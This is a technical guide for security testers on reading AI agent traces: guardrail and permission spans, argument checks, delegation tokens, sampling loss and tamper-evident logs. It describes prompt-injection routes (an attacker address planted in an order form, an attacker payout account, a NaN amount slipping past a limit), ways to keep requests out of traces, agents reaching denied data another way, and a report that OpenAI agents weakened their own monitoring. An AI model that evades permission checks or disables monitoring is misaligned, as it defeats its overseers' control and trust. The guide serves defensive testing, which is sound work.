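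Searching for errors is a poor substitute for checking these fields, because tools differ in whether they record a denial as an error. The Kubernetes example marks the denied authorization span as an error, while its audit span records the outcome of the same event as "failure". Mend's guardrail library, which also produces OpenTelemetry spans, records a block as a successful check and marks an error only when the guardrail itself crashes.

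The rule span shows why the gateway refused. No rule covered this deletion, and the gateway refuses anything that no rule allows. The attribute `security_rule.implicit` distinguishes this built-in behaviour from a rule that a developer named "default-deny". Without this span, the tester could not tell whether someone had prohibited the deletion or nobody had written a rule for it.

That difference affects how long the protection will last. In Cedar, the policy language AWS uses for agents, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. A default denial lasts only until someone adds a permission that covers the call.

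### The draft guardrail span and Microsoft's version

OpenTelemetry's draft pull request 3233 would add a span called apply_guardrail to the conventions. The span would record the type of decision, the target that the guardrail checked and the policy it applied. A separate finding event would record each problem the guardrail detected.

Microsoft has built this design into its OpenTelemetry library. The guardrail span should be a child of the operation it protects, such as a model call or a tool call. One operation can have several guardrail spans, and a tester has to read all of them because one guardrail may have allowed what another denied. The tool span opens before the guardrail decision, so its existence does not prove that the tool ran.

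Microsoft requires the record of a permission check to include only the type of target, such as "tool_call", and the decision. The policy, the reason and the identifier of the checked item are optional. For each finding, Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires a risk category and a severity, but not the policy that produced the finding.

Microsoft's sample code opens the span with the decision set to "allow", runs the guardrail, and then changes the decision to "deny". If the guardrail crashed before that change, the span would probably still read "allow". A tester who sees an "allow" with no findings should ask the developers which value their code sets at the start.

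### Where the proposals stand

None of these formats is an agreed standard. Kube Agentic Networking's *All Proposals by Status* lists the tracing proposal as "Provisional". The example trace is also outdated, since it uses the retired attribute gen_ai.system and an MCP session identifier. The project's companion proposal for the permission checks, *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking*, warns developers not to use it in production.

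The OpenTelemetry draft belongs to the GenAI conventions, which are also unfinished. In May 2026 the GitHub user eeee2345 proposed a competing design in *OTEP*, with five attributes for threat detection, including an action with the values "allow", "block", "warn" and "ask". A maintainer replied that the proposal was in the wrong place, and eeee2345 closed it the same day to continue the discussion in the GenAI repository.

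For now, testers are more likely to find vendors' own formats. Microsoft's finding events are named microsoft.security.finding, so a search for names beginning with gen_ai will miss them. Some agents may have no guardrail spans. Microsoft's *Agent observability*, written for a preview of its Agent 365 platform, lists the spans an agent needs before its developer can publish it in Microsoft's store. The required spans cover agent runs, tool runs and model calls, but not guardrails.

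### Whether the check covered the arguments

An "allow" for send_email may mean only that the assistant may send emails. It does not show that anything checked the recipient.

In agentgateway, a gateway for agent traffic, the rules for MCP calls can use the tool's name and target but not its arguments, and a developer who wants to check the arguments has to write a different type of policy, according to agentgateway. The gateway's access log can include the arguments because logging runs after the request. A tester could therefore find "allow" next to a complete recipient address that the rule could not read.

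The Kubernetes project's prototype also matches tool calls by name. In an example from Kube Agentic Networking, a rule for the tool get-sum covers a call to add 2 and 3, and it would cover any other numbers. Kube Agentic Networking explains that developers can get a stricter check by handing the decision to an outside service, which receives the tool's name, the arguments and the identity. In an example from AWS, a rule checks a specific value, allowing an agent to process refunds only below $500.

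Many agents have no permission check unless their developers add one. Mellafe Zuvic audited the source code of three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to payment functions. The aim was to find out whether the default code checks the actual argument values after the model requests a call and before the tool runs. A check counted only if it followed fixed rules and refused the call if anything went wrong.

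| Framework | What the default code restricts | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Which tools exist and, usually, the format of the arguments | Any value in the right format |
| LlamaIndex | Which tools exist | The arguments as the model wrote them |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Which actions the agent may use, and what the account key permits | Values such as the amount, the customer and the redirect address |

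Mellafe Zuvic calls the restrictions in the middle column "capability gating". They determine which tools the model can use, but not whether a particular use is acceptable. For example, a format check can reject a malformed account number, but it would accept an attacker's account number that is correctly formatted.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to acct_ATTACKER_999. LangChain's default code made the change in a mock payment system. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checking tool, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's approved list.

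If the developers of an agent built on these frameworks kept the defaults, there is no authorization decision to record, and a trace without one is accurate. LlamaIndex also leaves little evidence when the model tries to call a tool that does not exist. It returns a "not found" message to the model and records no security event.

One person did the audit by examining public code at particular versions, and later versions may differ. It did not test any live service or cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make its own checks. Because the audit describes defaults, it cannot establish that any given application is vulnerable. Developers can add their own checks, and LangChain offers an optional step in which a person approves the call. The audit gives a tester good reason to ask for the code that checks the arguments, but the tester needs evidence from the application itself to report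 a finding.

### Whether the rule was right

A check can read every argument and still apply a bad rule. An early version of ScopeGate had a mistake of this kind. It tested payments roughly like this:

```text
if amount > ceiling:  deny
```

The faulty check rejected payments greater than the ceiling. Any greater-than comparison with NaN ("not a number"), a special value computers use for invalid numeric results, is false, so a payment with an amount of NaN passed. The trace of that check would have contained a normal "allow". The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

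After this fix, none of 48 hand-written attempts to get past ScopeGate succeeded. In a further test, a language model received the reason for each denial and tried again for 40 rounds. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorised calls. These are small tests by the tool's developer, and Mellafe Zuvic does not present them as proof that nobody can bypass ScopeGate.

A rule may also work as written and still permit too much. If the limit is $500 per refund, an "allow" for $499 is correct even if it is the agent's tenth refund that hour. The tester has to compare the rule with what the company wants, which isn't recorded in the trace. On AWS, this means reading the final Cedar policy, because developers can describe a policy in ordinary language and have the service translate it into Cedar (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

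The data a rule relies on can also be wrong. Suppose sales staff may email anyone in the customer database, and the assistant adds new contacts from order forms. An attacker could put an address in an order form, wait for the assistant to save it, and then have the assistant send a message that passes the check. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. To test whether an application meets this requirement, the tester finds out when the address entered the database and looks for the trace of the request that added it.

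### Whether the decision took effect on the same call

Companies often try out a new policy before enforcing it. In AWS's service, a policy can be "ACTIVE" or "LOG_ONLY". The service evaluates both types for each request, but a log-only policy blocks nothing, so a call can go ahead even though the policy's recorded decision is "deny". AWS describes a similar setting for the whole policy engine, so a tester should check both settings.

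In log-only mode, the log may not record the policy's decision. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a trial from December 2025, before the service's general release, in which the gateway's log entries for allowed and denied calls looked identical. With enforcement on, a denied call produced an explicit error that no policy had determined the result, which is how a default denial appears in this service. AWS now lists spans among the data it provides for policies, and these may be more informative than the gateway log.

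The proposed formats differ in whether they record what the system enforced. In eeee2345's design, the recorded action is the decision that the system enforced. Microsoft's record has a field for the guardrail's decision but none for whether the application obeyed it, so the tester has to look for evidence that the tool ran.

Even an enforced "allow" may apply to a different version of the call from the one that ran. If the application checks the email and then rewrites the recipient, the decision span and the tool span can share a call identifier but have different addresses. The tester compares the arguments on both spans. When content capture is off, the tester can compare hashes instead, and Microsoft's record has an optional field for a hash of the checked content. The hashes match only if both components hashed exactly the same text, so an extra space in one copy causes a false alarm.

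### Ways around the check

A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. If an agent can also run shell commands and has the password for the customer database, it could delete a customer's data without calling delete_customer_data. The gateway's log would be correct but would not show the deletion.

Denied calls are a good place to start looking for ways around a permission check. Kube Agentic Networking notes that agents often retry with different arguments or another tool, and recommends keeping all attempts in one trace. The tester checks the spans after a denial for any step that reaches the same data another way. An agent may take such a step without malicious instructions, simply to finish its task.

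### Trace patterns and the findings they support

| Pattern | Finding it supports | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ran and there is no decision span | No recorded check on this call | A check that the developers did not instrument, or a span lost in collection |
| The decision came after the tool had started running | The check could not have prevented the call | An earlier check, or clocks that disagree between machines |
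| "Allow" with no rule, or with an implicit one | The system allows calls by default | A rule whose name the record leaves out |
| "Allow" although the check failed | The system lets calls through when its checks break | A second check that worked |
| "Deny", but the tool ran | Nobody enforced the decision | A tool span that records only the attempt |

To show that a permission decision came too late, the tester needs to know when the tool started running, which can be later than the start of the tool span. Claude Code makes this easier by recording the wait for the user's approval and the tool's execution as separate spans.

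A system may allow requests by default on purpose. Gateway API's *GEP-3779*, a proposal for traffic between services on Kubernetes, permits all traffic to a service that has no policy, unless a wider policy blocks it. Once the service has a policy, a request must match one of its rules. A tester may therefore see open access on a new tool server that has no policy yet and strict checks on an older one that does, even within the same system.

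A missing decision span is stronger evidence of a skipped check if the system is supposed to record every decision. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification requires an audit record for every decision, including each "allow". If a gateway follows it, a tool run without a record suggests that the call bypassed the gateway. In a system that records only denials, a tool run without a record is normal. The tester can check enforcement directly by using harmless data to make a call that the policy should refuse. If the tool runs anyway and its effect appears in the target system, the finding no longer depends on the missing span.

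## Whose authority the agent acted under

The permission record for the sales assistant's email listed the identity as the sales employee, acting through the assistant. Many logs would include only one of the two. An assessor with such a log might blame the employee for something the assistant did, or be unable to tell whose rights the assistant used.

### The user, the agent, the credential and the grant

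An assessor has to keep four things apart:

| | Sales assistant |
|---|---|
| User | The employee who asked about the discount |
| Agent | The assistant, which called send_email |
| Credential | The token (a piece of data, usually signed) that the mail service accepted as proof of the right to send |
| Grant | The permission that lets the assistant use the employee's mailbox |

The grant is the delegation itself. The employee may give it once, when connecting the mailbox, and the assistant may use it for months as tokens expire and new ones replace them.

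Logs often contain a client identifier, which can be mistaken for the agent's own name. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one application use another on a person's behalf, gives each registered application one of these identifiers. McGuinness (2026) points out in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that several agents can share one registration. If the company registered all its assistants together, the client identifier would not distinguish the sales assistant from one in human resources.

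### One email in three logs

The mail service's log entry for the email depends on the credential that the assistant presented. In these examples, "sub" is the subject, the party whose rights the token represents, and "act" is the actor, the party using them:

```text
1. The employee's own token
   {"action": "send_email", "to": "buyer@customer.example",
    "sub": "employee@company.example"}

2. A shared service account
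   {"action": "send_email", "to": "buyer@customer.example",
    "sub": "svc-assistants"}

3. A delegated token
   {"action": "send_email", "to": "buyer@customer.example",
    "sub": "employee@company.example",
    "act": {"sub": "sales-assistant"}}
```

| What the assessor wants to prove | Employee's token | Service account | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rights did the mail service apply? | The employee's | The account's | The employee's |
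| Did a person or an agent send the email? | No conclusion | Probably software | An agent |
| Which agent sent it? | No conclusion | No conclusion if agents share the account | The sales assistant |
| For which user? | The employee, if an agent sent it at all | No conclusion | The employee |
| Under which grant, and for which task? | No conclusion | No conclusion | No conclusion |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard that defines the "act" claim, describes an agent's use of the employee's own token as impersonation, because the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that services often log agents' calls as if the user had made them. If the agent instead uses a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, the log does not attribute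 the agent's actions to the employee, but it also does not show which employee the agent was acting for. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes both arrangements as common workarounds that destroy attribution.

The application's own trace may fill some of these gaps. If it contains the employee's identity and the send_email call, the tester can match that call to the mail service's entry by time and recipient. The match is doubtful if two employees email the same customer within seconds of each other.

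To get a delegated token, the assistant sends the authorization server one token for the employee and another for itself. Jones and colleagues explain that if it sends only the employee's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even when the server receives both, it may issue a token that names only the employee, so a tester should read the issued token rather than rely on the request. The mail service must also copy the "act" claim into its log, or the entry will look like the first example. A similar claim, "may_act", names a party that is allowed to act for the user but does not show that the party did so.

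If the sales assistant passes the job to a separate mail agent, the token can nest one actor inside another:

```text
"sub": "employee@company.example",
"act": {"sub": "mail-agent",
        "act": {"sub": "sales-assistant"}}
```

The outermost actor, the mail agent, is the one making the call. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only" and forbid services from using them in access decisions. McGuinness adds that the server issuing the current token has not necessarily authenticated them. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another draft, notes that the nested claim omits the limits each agent placed on the next, and that the delegating agent never confirms the handover cryptographically. The earlier actor's name is therefore a good lead but weaker evidence than the outermost actor's.

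Signatures from the agents themselves would be stronger evidence. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) proposes a design in which each agent signs its handover message and includes a hash of the previous one. The receiving agent can then verify every handover in the chain back to the user. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key passed on the task, but not that the employee wanted the result.

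### The confused deputy

Naming the user as well as the program matters because a program often has rights that its user lacks. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. According to UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler could write to a billing file that ordinary users could not change, and it let users choose where to save their debugging output. A user who chose the billing file made the compiler overwrite it. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's access to the file, not the user's.

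A log that recorded only the compiler's identity would show a permitted write. If it also recorded the user's identity, an assessor could see that the user who chose the file had no right to change it.

AI assistants have made this old problem more pressing. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) reports that in June 2026 attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts. They asked Meta's support assistant to attach their own email addresses to other people's accounts, then requested password resets.

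A delegated token helps when the user lacks the rights, because the service can check the user's permissions. It helps much less with prompt injection. If instructions in a customer's order form caused the sales assistant to send the email, the token would correctly name the employee and the assistant, both of whom may write to customers, but not the customer who wrote the instructions. The tester would still have to trace the recipient's address back to the order form.

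### Why ordinary telemetry does not identify the delegation

A delegated token names a user and an agent, but not a task. If the employee gives the assistant two jobs at once, the log entries for both contain the same two names. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that standard logs and traces cannot in general separate such jobs. Their argument has four premises:

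1. A delegation is a lasting permission from a user or service to an agent, and it can outlive any single trace.
2. The agent chooses its steps as it works. One delegation can therefore produce several unconnected traces, through parallel searches or later retries, and two delegations can use the same tools at the same time.
3. Standard telemetry records events, the causal links between them, and attributes of each event, such as the actor, action, resource, outcome and time.
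4. None of the recorded attributes encodes which delegation an event belongs to.

Different assignments of events to delegations can therefore fit the same telemetry. Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with six events by one agent that holds two delegations, d1 and d2. The columns "By trace" and "By tool" show the two assignments they compare. The tool rule assigns every Drive event to d1.

| Event | Trace | By trace | By tool | Events 5 and 6 swapped |
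|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a Drive file | A | d1 | d1 | d1 |
| 2. Read Slack | B | d2 | d2 | d2 |
| 3. Read another Drive file | A | d1 | d1 | d1 |
| 4. Read a Confluence page | B | d2 | d2 | d2 |
| 5. Post to Slack | B | d2 | d2 | d1 |
| 6. Write to Drive | A | d1 | d1 | d2 |

The published example contains an error. All the Drive events are in trace A and all the others are in trace B, so the two rules produce the same assignment. Swapping events 5 and 6 produces a different one, and the difference would matter in an investigation. Suppose event 3 read a confidential price list. Under the trace rule, the delegation that read the list wrote only to Drive, but under the swapped assignment it posted to Slack instead, where the prices may have leaked.

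The slip does not affect the general proof. Any set of at least two events can be divided between d1 and d2 in more than one way, with at least one event under each. The telemetry is the same for every division because it does not depend on the assignment. Six events can be divided this way in 62 ways. Mishra and Sharad call the assignment non-identifiable, meaning that even perfect analysis of the data could not recover it.

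The argument rests almost entirely on the fourth premise, that nothing in the record depends on the delegation. The conclusion follows directly from that premise, but the premise may be false for a given system. If the mail service logs an identifier for each token and the authorization server logs the grant behind it, an assessor can join the two logs to recover the delegation.

The proof also treats every assignment as possible, but if d2 gave no access to Drive and the permission checks worked, event 6 must belong to d1. Grouping by trace gives the right answer for a simple assistant that handles each question in one trace under one grant. The ambiguity is most serious for agents that work for hours, retry in the background or serve several tasks at once.

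### How much an identifier solves

Mishra and Sharad argue that putting a session or task identifier on every event is not enough to show whose authority an agent acted under, because these identifiers break up when work moves between agents, multiply with retries, and cannot represent one delegation created under another. They also consider storing a delegation identifier as an ordinary OpenTelemetry attribute, but object that the attribute alone sets no rules for who may issue it, how it passes to sub-agents, or what a missing value means.

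These objections are much stronger against a session identifier than against one that the system issues with the grant and copies onto every call:

| Objection | Session identifier | Identifier issued with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation: each agent starts its own session | Serious | Solved if every agent passes the identifier on |
| Retries: one delegation produces many sessions | Serious | Solved, because each retry has the same identifier |
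| Re-delegation: a sub-agent gets its own, narrower grant | Serious | Needs a second field that names the parent grant |
| Unclear absence: no value could mean no delegation or no record | Serious | Needs an explicit "unknown" value and a list of the tools covered |
| Inconsistent names: tools describe the same action differently | Remains | Remains, but makes searching harder without changing the assignment |

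Mishra and Sharad's solution relies on such an identifier. Their event format requires a delegation_id, which a gateway assigns. An optional field, delegation_parent_id, records lineage, so an investigator can start from the employee's grant and collect everything that sub-agents did under it. A correctly issued identifier therefore removes the non-identifiability for every event that passes through the gateway. The rest of their design makes the identifier trustworthy and easier to search by.

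An assessor cannot tell from the delegation_id whether the user wanted the action. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales data, then a table of employees' pay, and shares a detailed breakdown in a large Slack channel. All of these steps have the same delegation_id, whether the model made a bad decision or followed an injected instruction.

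Splitting work across delegations can also hide a pattern. Mishra and Sharad describe an insider who creates ten delegations to read ten sensitive documents and an eleventh to share them. Each delegation looks minor on its own, so the assessor should group events by user as well as by delegation.

A compromised agent can replace the identifier in a request header with one from somebody else's delegation. To guard against this, the gateway has to issue the identifier, tie it to the authenticated user and session, and reject or flag any call where they don't match. Mishra and Sharad treat anything the agent adds as an untrusted hint. They also suggest searching for a delegation_id that appears with more than one user, but this would miss an agent that switches between two delegations of the same user. A tester can try the forgery by making a call with one test account's credential and another's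 delegation identifier. If the log accepts the combination, its delegation field is weak evidence.

### Results from simulated workflows

Mishra and Sharad measured the problem in 3,000 simulated runs of each of three workflows. They counted how many unconnected pieces each delegation split into and how many of its events an investigator would find by grouping on trace identifiers. Only 60% to 80% of events had a trace identifier.

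| Workflow | Pieces per delegation (median) | Share of events found by trace (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads across several tools | 35 | 6% |
| Several cooperating agents | 1 | 100% |
| Retries and backtracking | 55 | 4% |

Grouping by trace failed badly for parallel and repeated work. It worked for cooperating agents because the simulator happened to give each delegation one connected trace. The experiment therefore does not test the case most prominent in the argument, in which sub-agents on different systems produce separate traces.

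Other methods, such as grouping events that were close in time, typically found all of a delegation's events. This alone doesn't show that the methods work well, because putting every event in one group would achieve the same result. Mishra and Sharad do not report how many unrelated events each method included. Their text and results table also differ on which method produced some of the figures, including the worst case for ambiguity.

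The paper's own format was guaranteed a perfect score because the gateway that supplied the correct answers also wrote the identifiers. The overhead measurements are more useful. In a small deployment, the extra fields added 247 bytes to a 341-byte event, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

### The 2026 gap analysis of multi-agent systems

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how much of this protection developers get by default. They assumed that an attacker fully controls what the model writes and asked whether the agent could still exceed the rights delegated to it. The four threats they considered were a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task does not need, and a compromised sub-agent.

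From these they derived eight requirements. The two most relevant to an assessor are that every agent's authority should trace back to a human grant, and that a tamper-evident log should tie each sensitive action to its chain of delegation. The others are that:

- each handover can only narrow the agent's rights
- credentials work only for the agent they were issued to
- credentials expire quickly
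- keys change automatically
- revoking a grant takes effect promptly
- software outside the model makes the permission decisions

| System | Method | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent in place of a model | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 version | Read the specification | One in full (short-lived credentials), five in part |

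MCP does better because it uses OAuth, and its tokens work only for the server they name. But it does not record how authority passed from one agent to another. Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP inconsistently, listing audit as "absent" in one table and "partial" in another.

Mellafe Zuvic audited permission checks using different methods and reached the same conclusion about LangGraph's defaults. A tester should therefore expect a LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen application to have no delegation record unless its developers built one, and should ask to see any such record.

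Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every tool call. It stopped all four threats and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it, though the system without the broker gave every agent full access by design. The tests used no live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

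One attack succeeded, as they had expected. An attacker who could present the victim agent's identity could use its stolen token. The "act" claim has the same limit, since the agent's name in a log is only as reliable as the system's method of authenticating that agent. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without any authentication and so had no verified caller to log.

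### Chains that cross agents and companies

Logs designed for agents can still omit the user. The sample audit record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has fields for the calling agent, the agent it called, the permission scopes and the workflow, but none for the user or the grant of permission. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, would require every trace entry to show who requested, planned and executed the action, and under whose authority. Few companies seem to have records this complete. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

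When an agent acts on another company's systems, the evidence linking its actions to an account may be split between parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the affected service sees the harmful actions, while the model's vendor has the logs that connect them to an account. In one incident, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was reconstructing an autonomous attack on its infrastructure while OpenAI separately discovered unusual activity in the evaluation that had caused the attack. A tester whose client uses outside agents should find out in advance which identifiers both sides record.

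*Auditable Agents* (2026) defines attribution completeness as the fraction of actions for which an investigator can recover the full chain of responsibility, from the user through each agent and tool to the service. A tester can estimate this fraction by running several tasks at once, each with its own planted document and recipient address. A colleague who does not know the plan then tries to match actions to tasks using only the delegation records. At least two of the tasks should come from the same account and use the same agent, so that the colleague cannot tell them apart by the names of the user and the agent.

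## Whether a trace is complete and unaltered

Delegation identifiers, permission decisions and tool spans are useful to an assessor only if they reached the trace store and nobody changed them afterwards. Suppose the tester repeats the discount question and finds no send_email span. The assistant may not have sent an email this time, or it may have sent one that is missing from the trace. Three properties of the record determine which conclusion is safe:

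| Property | Meaning | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every relevant step produces a span in the right trace | Nobody instrumented the tool; an administrator or agent switched recording off; two services lost the trace context between them |
| Retention | Every recorded span reaches the store complete and stays there | Sampling left the trace out; a full queue or failed export lost the span; a size limit cut an attribute short; the store deleted old traces |
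| Integrity | Nobody changed the record after the software wrote it | An administrator, an attacker or the agent itself edited the stored trace |

### Steps outside the trace

A tool span can omit what the tool's code did, as with the script audit.py. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, address this with a second record from the operating system, which lists processes, file changes and network connections. Their portable collector takes samples, so it can miss short-lived activity, and they warn against treating these gaps as evidence that nothing happened. The collector also increased the median running time of three test workloads by 62% to 409%, so it suits a test environment better than a production system.

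Broken trace context is harder to notice because the span exists, but in a different trace. If the sales assistant puts emails in a queue that does not carry the trace identifier, the send_email span becomes the root of a new trace. The email still goes out and ordinary tests still pass. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one such break in 673 of 1,133 services on a large video platform. Those are conventional services, so the rate for AI applications may differ.

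A tester who finds no email span should therefore search the whole store for root spans with the email tool's name. A match does not prove that the request caused the call. When Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls that looked like new roots, only 15.6% belonged to a request whose context had been lost. In 53.3% of cases, no user request had caused the call or the developers had detached it on purpose. To tell these cases apart, they replay the requests and compare the recorded calls with those from a period when the service is idle. A call that also appears during the idle period is probably unrelated to the request.

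### The arithmetic of sampling

OpenTelemetry's libraries keep every trace by default, but operators of busy systems often keep only a random share. The usual method, head sampling, makes the decision when the request arrives. Suppose the operator keeps 10% of traces and the tester makes five attack runs, each with its own trace. The chance that all five are missing is:

```text
(1 − 0.1)^5 = 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59
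```

If an application stores a random 10% of its traces and a tester runs an attack five times, there is a 59% chance that none of the test's traces are stored, even if every attack worked. The tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If an attack enters in one turn of a conversation and takes effect in another, and each turn is sampled separately, the chance of having both traces is only 1%.

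OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that 1% of a busy system's traces can represent the rest very accurately. That is true of common behaviour, such as typical response times, but a tester is looking for one particular run, which the sample may not include.

In tail sampling, the operator's system decides whether to keep a trace after most or all of it is complete, so it can keep every trace with an error or a long delay. This does little for security testing, because a successful attack often finishes quickly and without errors.

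The solution is to keep every trace from the tester's accounts:

```text
if the user is a test account:   keep the whole trace
otherwise:                       keep 10% of traces at random
all later spans:                 follow the decision for the first span
```

OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for its tracing libraries, gives a similar example of a shop that keeps every checkout and 10% of most other requests. With this rule, sampling removes none of the five attack runs, provided every service follows the first sampling decision.

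A head sampler can use only the attributes that exist when the span starts, so if the application identifies the user later, the operator needs tail sampling. If one account plants a document and another retrieves it, both must be test accounts. Work that starts a new trace also needs the test label. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends the simpler approach of recording all model and agent calls instead of sampling them.

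An outsider may also be able to influence whether a request is recorded. By default, OpenTelemetry's libraries follow the recording flag in the traceparent header. If the application accepts this header from the internet, an attacker could send one ending in "00" to keep a request from being recorded, even on a system that otherwise records everything. A tester can check for this by sending one such request.

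### Dropped spans and shortened values

The tracing library puts finished spans in a queue, which holds 2,048 by default, and drops spans when the queue is full. An automated test that runs many attacks at once could fill the queue if the trace store responds slowly. If an export fails permanently, the library discards that batch of up to 512 spans by default. Some serverless platforms suspend a program as soon as it replies, before it has sent its last spans.

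The tester can ask the operator for the collector's counts of dropped spans from before and after the test. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* recommends watching this counter, but the counter can't include spans that the application lost before they reached the collector.

A span can also arrive with parts missing. By default, OpenTelemetry allows 128 attributes per record and values of any length, according to the monitoring company Observe. Operators can set stricter limits, and a sample configuration from Microsoft cuts each value at 4 KB, or roughly 700 words of English. An injected instruction near the end of a long prompt would then be missing from the trace. Several prompts that stop at exactly the same length are a sign of such a limit.

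Google Cloud keeps traces in its standard store for 30 days, and customers cannot change this period. A tester who may need the evidence later should export it during the test.

### When a missing span is evidence

According to *Auditable Agents*, distinguishing a step that did not occur from one that was not recorded is an open measurement problem, and solving it may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. Few applications have such markers, so as a control, the tester needs to perform a known action that should leave a span and check whether it does.

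For the sales assistant, this can be the same test email that checks whether a search works. There are three possible results:

- The message arrives and the span appears. Recording worked for this tool and this account at that moment.
- The message arrives and there is no span. The trace is incomplete, which is worth reporting, and the absence of other send_email spans proves nothing.
- No message arrives. The control has failed, whatever the trace contains, and the tester has to repeat it.

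One successful control is weak evidence that a trace is complete if spans go missing at random. After 20 successes out of 20, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 out of 60, the upper limit is about 5%. Testers should run the controls among the attack runs and under the same load, because a queue that handles one request may overflow during a burst.

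If the controls succeed and the trace of an attack run has no send_email span, the tester can reasonably report that the assistant did not call that tool, but not that it sent no email. An agent with a shell could have sent one through a script, which the controls did not test. The controls also offer little protection against someone who deliberately removes a span, who could leave the control spans in place.

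### Hash chains and signatures

Anyone who can edit the trace store could delete the email span or change its recipient. The agent itself may also interfere with the record. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Protection against editing seems to be rare. Wang and colleagues' June 2026 survey of agent provenance found no mention of signing or tamper evidence (protection that makes later changes detectable) in the descriptions of the tracing systems it reviewed. The survey relied on published descriptions of a selected set of works, so it may have missed protection that some systems have. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and also found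 none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

A hash chain is the most common form of tamper evidence. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for agents, calculates a hash for each log entry roughly like this:

```text
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n−1), n, content of entry n )
```

If someone changes the recipient in entry 3, the stored hash of entry 3 no longer matches its content. Correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 4, and the same problem repeats with each later entry to the end of the log. A person who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash, so the operator has to regularly copy the newest hash to a place that this person cannot edit. A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

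Neither method shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues showed this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log, then made aider omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false records after aider wrote them.

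Careful reading does not reliably expose altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people to identify the altered records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

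### Comparing records from different writers

To find an omission, the tester needs a second record that the application does not write. The sales assistant's email may have two such records: the log of a gateway that tool calls pass through, and the log of the mail service that receives them.

| Application's trace | Gateway's log | Mail service's log | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email span | Call | Message | The records agree that the assistant sent the email |
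| No span | Call | Message | The application did not record the span, or lost it |
| Email span | No call | Message | The call bypassed the gateway, or the gateway lost its entry |
| No span | No call | Message | The agent used another route, or someone else used the account |
| Email span, "sent" | Call | No message | The tool reported success too early, or the mail service lost its entry |

An assessor has to compare the mail service's log and the trace in both directions to find emails missing from the trace and spans with no matching email in the log.

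Dai and colleagues tested this approach with an outside log that recorded all traffic between the agent software and the model, as well as the processes and file changes on the machine. In the fairest test, they set the comparison rules before creating the records. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had lost tool calls from its traces in 19 of 28 runs without any interference. When the model requested several calls at once, for instance, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. These calls were never carried out, but a tester looking for signs that an injection had influenced the model would want to see them.

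Comparing a trace with other logs takes preparation, because software often reformats text legitimately before storing it. In an earlier test, 37 of 115 unaltered records raised alarms even with the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had defined in advance. Emails are easier to compare if all the logs contain the same call identifier, and without one a match may be ambiguous. Wong and Chen's tool doesn't link a command to a process if more than one process fits.

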